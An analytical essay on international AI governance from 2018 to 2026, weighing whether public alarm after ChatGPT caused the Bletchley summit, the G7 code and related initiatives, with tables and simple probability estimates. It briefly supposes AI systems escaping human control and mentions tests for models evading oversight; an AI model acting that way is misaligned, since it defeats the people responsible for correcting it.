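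Sunak had promised to push for "the first ever international statement about the nature of these risks". Two days before the summit, the G7 had listed several of them, including weapons and self-replication, in its code of instructions for companies. But the governments at Bletchley described the risks rather than instructing companies, and four times as many countries took part.

### China's signature

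China was one of those countries. It does not belong to the G7, the OECD, the Global Partnership or the Council of Europe, so it could not have signed the texts those organisations produced in 2023. CSIS counts China among nine countries at Bletchley that were outside the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership, along with Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates.

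A cause can change who takes part in an initiative even when it changes little else. The G7 code covered severe risks in more detail than the declaration, and it would have existed without the summit. The summit added agreement from countries beyond the G7 and its partners, including China, the only country besides the United States that seemed able to build the most advanced models at scale. China had already endorsed the G20's AI principles, but those did not deal with catastrophic harm.

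The first announcement did not include China's invitation. In June officials stressed the importance of "likeminded allies". By October Sunak was defending China's presence against people who wanted to exclude it, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power.

Inviting China fits the explanation based on warnings. If an AI system might escape human control, it matters little whether it was built in Beijing or San Francisco. A government that wanted to write the rules with its allies before China did would have left China out. A host seeking prestige might also have invited China, because its signature made the summit look global. But the invitation was politically risky at home and in Washington, and Martin presumed that Sunak had to secure American consent for it.

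China's participation was limited. The agreement on testing new models covered only "like-minded governments", as Sunak (2023) called them in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. Martin described them as a Western subset of those present. Delegates could agree on dangers that no government admitted to wanting, but they avoided some others. According to CSIS, the cybersecurity talks seem to have covered only attackers who do not work for a state, although American officials worry a great deal about Chinese government hackers.

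### The later summits as a test

If the warnings explain the summit's subject, the subject should have changed at later summits, when governments became less interested in catastrophe. The summits' names suggest that it did, since only the British one had "safety" in its title. *AI Safety Summit 2023*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the later meetings as the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026 and an AI Summit in Geneva planned for 2027.

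The summits' focus changed gradually. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, but frontier safety remained central.

Safety was no longer the central topic at the Paris summit in February 2025. The French government emphasised investment, jobs, open technology and the environment. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. At the New Delhi summit a year later, the Indian government focused on development and poorer countries' access to AI.

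One objection is that each host chose a subject that suited its own interests. France had AI companies to promote, and India had long wanted developing countries to have more influence. If so, the changes are weak evidence of how worried governments were, and a French summit in 2023 might have looked much like the one in 2025.

The reply is partly right, but it does not explain what happened in countries that were not hosting. The two governments that had done most to promote the word "safety" at Bletchley both dropped it from the names of their institutes in 2025. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, to emphasise crime and national security, and the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

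Both governments had also changed hands since then, so new leaders could account for the new names, just as new hosts account for the new themes. But leaders and hosts do respond to public attention. A French or Indian host would have found it awkward to ignore catastrophic risk in late 2023, and easy by 2025. The later summits are moderate evidence that the theme depended on the warnings, but they cannot show how much.

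The summits continued after their focus shifted away from catastrophic risk. Attention to catastrophe may have been necessary to start them, but once they existed, other governments wanted to host them for their own purposes. A large gathering of leaders and technology executives appeals to a host whatever the topic.

### The report and the institutes

The parts of Bletchley with their own staff stayed closest to the original subject. Bengio's team published an interim version of the State of the Science report before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, and the second in February 2026. Each came out shortly before a summit that was mainly about other subjects.

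In October 2023, Sunak proposed that a "truly global expert panel" write the report, with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit. The British government instead chose a narrower arrangement. It commissioned Bengio to lead a group of academic writers and provided the secretariat, while the countries' representatives formed an advisory panel. This was quicker because governments did not have to negotiate the text, but it tied the report to one country's budget.

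The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* described the British institute as the first government-backed organisation of its kind. Its job was to test new models for everything from bias to loss of control. Until then, as Sunak had complained, only the companies developing AI were testing its safety. Several other governments set up similar institutes, and in Seoul ten countries and the EU agreed to connect them in a network.

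The British institute continued much of its work under its new name. It dropped bias and freedom of speech from its priorities in 2025, but it still tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and for signs that they might evade human control. The declaration's passages on frontier AI cover both subjects.

Geneva should be a better test than Paris or New Delhi. Switzerland is another new host with no particular reputation for alarm about AI, and its summit will be the first since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Loss of control should remain a minor subject there if the hosts' interests determine the theme, and return to the main agenda if public attention does.

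## Would similar initiatives have come anyway?

One general argument is that most of the 2023 initiatives would have appeared without the surge, because governments were already launching AI initiatives regularly and mostly reused what they had. The opposing argument is that international work on AI had stalled or stayed at a low level until the surge changed that.

### The argument from momentum

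1. International AI initiatives were already appearing regularly before ChatGPT.
2. The initiatives of 2023 drew on older bodies and principles.
3. So most of them would have come anyway.

Figures support the first premise. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses an inventory maintained by the Council of Europe. International organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, compared with 154 from national authorities, and moved ahead in 2020. The paper also gives two reasons why governments wanted international rules, neither of which depended on ChatGPT: AI's effects cross borders, and the largest developers work in many countries at once.

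However, the inventory is a crude measure. The Council of Europe's *Datavisualisation of AI initiatives* describes it as a non-exhaustive collection of documents, so a committee's study can count as much as a treaty. The Council is also among the organisations with the most entries in its own collection. Still, governments did agree on major AI texts at the OECD in 2019 and at UNESCO in 2021.

The second premise is largely true, but the existence of an older text does not give anyone a reason to use it. The G7 countries had the OECD Principles for four years before they wrote a code for AI developers, and the UN advisory body remained a proposal for three years. Defenders of the argument can reply that a G7 text on AI was nearly certain in 2023, because the G7 has to announce something every year and Japan had already put AI on that year's agenda. This reply doesn't apply to the Bletchley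 summit, which was not on any forum's calendar.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If AI initiatives appear regularly, we should expect some in 2023, but not necessarily a code of conduct that covers self-replicating models or a summit on losing control of AI.

### The argument from the surge

1. Earlier proposals had stalled.
2. Heads of government had rarely taken part.
3. Frontier models were on no international agenda.
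4. So the surge made the difference.

The UN advisory body had stalled, and the Global Partnership on AI was struggling. But UNESCO finished its Recommendation in 2021, and in 2022 the Council of Europe began drafting its treaty while Dutch officials prepared a summit on military AI. A defender of the first premise could plausibly reply that these projects already had a mandate or a responsible minister, whereas the UN proposal needed leaders to push for it. The premise would then apply only to some proposals.

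The best objection to the second premise is that Trudeau and Macron personally proposed an AI panel in 2018, and G7 leaders endorsed a common vision for AI the same year. But both times, AI was one subject among many, and leaders' interest seems to have grown a great deal by 2023. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reports that in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, AI came up twice in 2017 and in about 39 speeches in 2023, while mentions of digital technologies only doubled, from 47 to 94. Because the comparison covers only those two years, it doesn't show how much of the increase came after ChatGPT.

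American and EU officials drafted a joint AI roadmap before ChatGPT's release. It mentions the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems", but only in a list of things that make AI hard to test. No government is known to have proposed an international meeting on the subject before 2023.

Even if all three premises hold, progress in AI could have led to similar initiatives without a surge of public attention. OpenAI would still have built GPT-4, and officials might have learned what it could do from the company or their own experts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did not lead to any summit, but this only partly answers the objection because GPT-3 was much weaker. The surge argument is better evidence that the surge hastened government work on frontier models than that governments would otherwise have ignored them.

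### Counting the initiatives

How often new initiatives appeared before the surge depends on what counts as one. The list below includes initiatives whose main subject is AI and whose membership is not confined to one region, such as Latin America or South-East Asia. Governments count as members if they have joined, were invited to join, or belong to the organisation in charge. Each initiative counts once, and revisions, follow-up meetings and plans that became part of another initiative do not count.

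Eleven of the 17 AI frameworks in Natorski's table meet this rule. The other six are regional or started outside the period. Four initiatives not in the table also qualify: the G7's 2018 vision, the G20 principles, the EU–US roadmap and the UN advisory body. The term "new framework" follows Natorski's distinction between new arrangements and work by existing organisations.

| Initiative | First official step | Public launch | New framework? |
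|---|---|---|---|
| G7 common vision for AI | 2018 | June 2018 | No |
| OECD AI Principles | 2018 | May 2019 | No |
| G20 AI principles | 2019 | June 2019 | No |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2018 | June 2020 | Yes |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 2020 | September 2020 | Yes |
| NATO AI strategy | 2021 | October 2021 | No |
| UNESCO Recommendation | 2019 | November 2021 | No |
| EU–US AI roadmap | 2022 | December 2022 | No |
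| Hague summit on military AI | 2021 | February 2023 | Yes |
| US-led declaration on military AI | 2023 | February 2023 | Yes |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 2023 | May 2023 | No |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | 2023 | October 2023 | Yes |
| UN advisory body | 2020 | October 2023 | No |
| Bletchley summit | 2023 | November 2023 | Yes |
| Council of Europe treaty | 2019 | September 2024 | No |

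The yearly totals look quite different depending on which date we use.

| Method | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, by public launch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| All, by first official step | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| New frameworks only, by public launch | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| New frameworks only, by first official step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

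Governments and organisations launched an average of 1.6 initiatives a year from 2018 to 2022, and six in 2023. The Poisson formula gives a sense of how unusual that is. If events happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of exactly k events in a year is:

chance = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

In a Poisson model with the earlier average of 1.6 launches a year, the chance of six or more in 2023 is about 0.6 per cent. If we instead date initiatives by their first official step, the earlier average rises to 2.2 and the 2023 count falls to four. The chance of four or more is then 18 per cent, which is not unusual. Much of the 2023 peak in launches therefore consists of older projects becoming public.

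The two bottom rows leave out revived and adapted initiatives. We have to leave them out of the earlier years too, when most initiatives also came from existing organisations. Counted by launch date, there were two new frameworks in the previous five years and four in 2023. Leaving out the revived and adapted initiatives makes 2023 look more exceptional, but if the momentum argument were right, we would expect it to look less so.

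These numbers are small, and a different counting rule would change them. For example, the Chinese initiative and the declaration on military AI both began as texts that one government wrote for others to support. Excluding them reduces the 2023 total to four by launch and two by first step, which is about the earlier average. The count also gives a NATO strategy the same weight as the Bletchley summit.

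New initiatives appeared every year from 2018 to 2022, so the first premise of the momentum argument is correct. But at that rate we would expect about two launches in 2023, and there were six. The earlier rate is therefore not enough to support the claim that most of the six would have come that year anyway.

### UNESCO and The Hague

Nearly all countries were able to agree on principles for AI without a surge of public alarm. UNESCO's member states decided in November 2019 to prepare a recommendation on AI ethics, and they adopted it two years later. Experts wrote the first draft. According to Natorski, governments then negotiated the text over objections from Russia and Iran, which wanted individual states to keep control of AI rules.

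UNESCO's Recommendation also influenced the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics, which Latin American and Caribbean governments issued in October 2023, at the height of the diplomatic activity. The declaration's timing fits the surge, but most of its content dates from 2021. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, found that it adopts all ten UNESCO principles.

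UNESCO's Recommendation is weaker evidence about whether initiatives on frontier AI would have come anyway. It covers AI ethics in general, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was only an observer when governments adopted it.

The Hague summit on military AI is the best evidence of momentum, because its planning is unusually well documented. In April 2019 the Dutch parliament passed a motion asking the government to promote binding international rules on potential new weapons of mass destruction. By 11 October 2021 the government planned to hold a conference on military AI in late 2022, according to a ministerial letter in the *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

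Ministers later moved the conference to early 2023 to fit around other international meetings. By July 2022 they were already discussing possible political outcomes with 17 countries, as they reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2022). The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, announced the dates at the UN that September, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022). Registration opened on 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

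By the time of the summit in February, the press was connecting it with ChatGPT. Rappler, a Philippine news site, noted that interest in AI was "at all-time highs thanks to the launch" of the chatbot. This attention may have brought the summit more publicity, but cannot have caused it.

The Hague summit therefore shows that governments did not need the surge to hold an AI summit. It is weaker evidence about whether Bletchley would have happened without the surge. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the Hague summit around military uses of AI, which diplomats had discussed in a narrower form since UN talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. Even so, Rappler reported beforehand that it was unclear whether the 50 countries attending would endorse even a weak statement. Frontier AI had no comparable history of negotiation in 2022, and no plan like the Dutch one for a summit on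 it has come to light.

### The same forum before and after ChatGPT

The EU–US Trade and Technology Council is close to a controlled comparison, because the same officials worked on AI before and after ChatGPT's release. The two sides announced in May 2022 that they would write a roadmap on measuring AI risks. On 29 November, the day before the release, EU governments received a revised draft of the next joint statement with the roadmap attached, according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022).

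The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (1 December 2022) sets out plans to agree on shared terms, cooperate on technical standards and track existing and emerging risks, with a group of experts for each task. It does not mention generative AI or chatbots.

The officials met again in Sweden on 31 May 2023. The three expert groups had started work as planned and produced a list of 65 key AI terms. The officials decided to "add special emphasis on generative AI" to the roadmap, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023). Without the surge, the groups and the list would almost certainly still have existed, but the new emphasis probably would not have come so soon.

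The idea of a code of conduct was also new. Margrethe Vestager, a vice-president of the European Commission, said at the meeting that the two sides were drawing up a voluntary code and would have a draft within weeks. Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reports two reasons for the code: Vestager called generative AI "a complete game changer", and the EU's AI Act would not take effect for two to three years even in the best case. The product shock made the problem seem urgent, and the wait for the Act made a voluntary code attractive.

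The extinction statement had appeared the day before the ministerial. CSIS's *Key Takeaways from the TTC Ministerial in Sweden* suggests that it gave the discussions "a new weight". The statement may have changed the mood, but it could not have produced the plan for a code in one day. The AI section of the ministerial's joint statement mentions neither the code nor extinction.

Vestager's code never became a separate text. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) says that the Commission worked on a code with its G7 partners after announcing its intention in Sweden. European officials had publicly proposed a code seven weeks before American companies made their promises to the White House, which makes it more likely that the G7 would have written one even without those promises.

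### China's initiative and rivalry

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China called for tests based on levels of risk, help for developing countries and UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI".

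Eto argues in *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* (2023) that Beijing sees AI rulemaking as a competition. Siding with developing countries could win China their support and set it apart from the West. The initiative's text is short and lacks depth, but China published it in English as well as Chinese, which Eto takes as a sign that China wanted to reach foreign audiences quickly.

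The timing of China's announcement and its promotion of the initiative support the view that rivalry was a cause. Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that the announcement came two weeks before the British summit and helped China set the tone. China sent the text to the UN within days, and its delegation then promoted the initiative at Bletchley, as Xinhua (2023) reported.

But the rivalry also had sources other than the surge. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the initiative as partly an alternative to American restrictions of this kind, which also explains the complaint about obstruction. China had also been announcing global initiatives regularly, with Xi presenting one on development in 2021, another on security in 2022 and a third on civilisation in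 March 2023.

Xi would therefore have had a motive, a model and a platform without the surge. But it is unclear why he would have chosen AI that October if the G7 had not been writing a code and Britain had not been preparing a summit. In 2020 China's foreign minister announced a similar initiative on data security, which Eto says received little attention afterwards. Rivalry was probably the immediate cause of the 2023 initiative, and the surge contributed by prompting China's rivals to act on AI first.

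### Why so much happened at once

China's announcement, the UN advisory body, the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration all appeared between 18 October and 1 November, the last three within a week of one another. President Biden also signed an executive order on AI on the day the G7 published its code. If four events fall on random days of the year, the chance that they all fall within two weeks of one another is about 1 in 4,500 (roughly 4 × w³, where w is two weeks as a fraction of a year).

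This figure exaggerates the coincidence, since diplomats hold more events in October than in August and the four dates are not a random sample. Even so, it is hard to believe the announcements were unconnected. The British government had announced in August that its summit would be in early November, so everyone else had time to plan around it.

There is also direct evidence that governments were responding to one another. Guterres, for example, decided not to compete with the British summit, and Sunak reportedly wanted to avoid duplicating the G7's work. Fumio Kishida, who joined the summit by video, discussed the G7 statement published two days earlier and promised a fuller framework by the end of the year, according to Eto.

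Four connected announcements provide less evidence than four independent ones, much as interviewing four people from one household tells a pollster less than interviewing four strangers. Statisticians estimate the loss with a formula for the effective number of observations:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of observations and r is the average correlation between them, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete dependence). Nobody has measured r for the four announcements of October 2023. If r were 0.5, they would provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent cases. If it were 0.8, they would provide as much as 1.2.

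People who credit the surge should therefore be careful not to count the same effect several times. If alarm about AI led Britain to hold a summit, and the summit led other governments to rush their own announcements, the alarm may have had only one direct effect. These connections also make the 0.6 per cent probability of six launches in a year less reliable, because the Poisson formula assumes that events are independent.

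The argument from momentum has the same problem. The G20 principles of 2019 came from the OECD's, so the two are not independent evidence that governments were working on AI. The Hague summit and the US declaration on military AI, two of the six launches in 2023, are also closely related, because the United States launched the declaration at the summit.

Without the Bletchley summit, the G7 and UN initiatives would probably still have gone ahead, but with different dates and publicity. The G7 had set its end-of-year deadline before Britain announced the summit, and Guterres had his own reasons for wanting an advisory body. If the surge of concern had never happened, the G7 would have lacked its reason for turning to generative AI, and there would have been no demand for a summit.

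### Old initiatives in lists of new ones

Surveys of AI governance can make the effect of the surge look larger than it was. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, write that ChatGPT's launch increased awareness of advanced AI, "prompting an unprecedented wave of policy responses". Their examples, which include the summits in Britain, South Korea and France, are fair. But in the next paragraph they list other international efforts that "have emerged", starting with the OECD Principles, the Global Partnership and UNESCO's Recommendation, all of which predate ChatGPT.

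Scholefield and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused these older initiatives, and they give the correct years of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Their subject is proposals for future treaties, not the history of earlier ones. Still, a reader who skims the two paragraphs could easily think that all the initiatives listed were responses to ChatGPT. The year 2024 beside the Council of Europe treaty is more misleading, because even a careful reader could not tell that work on it began in 2019.

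Other surveys contain more obvious mistakes. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) dates ChatGPT's launch to 29 November 2023, almost exactly a year late, which would put both the Hiroshima and Bletchley summits before ChatGPT. It also dates the start of efforts to align countries' AI rules to the Hiroshima summit, leaving out earlier work by the OECD and UNESCO.

Earlier work can also receive too much credit. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration "build on top of and interconnect with" a list of other initiatives. The OECD Principles belong on that list, but it also includes the UN's Global Digital Compact, which governments did not adopt until September 2024. The 2023 texts cannot have built on the finished agreement, though they may connect with it.
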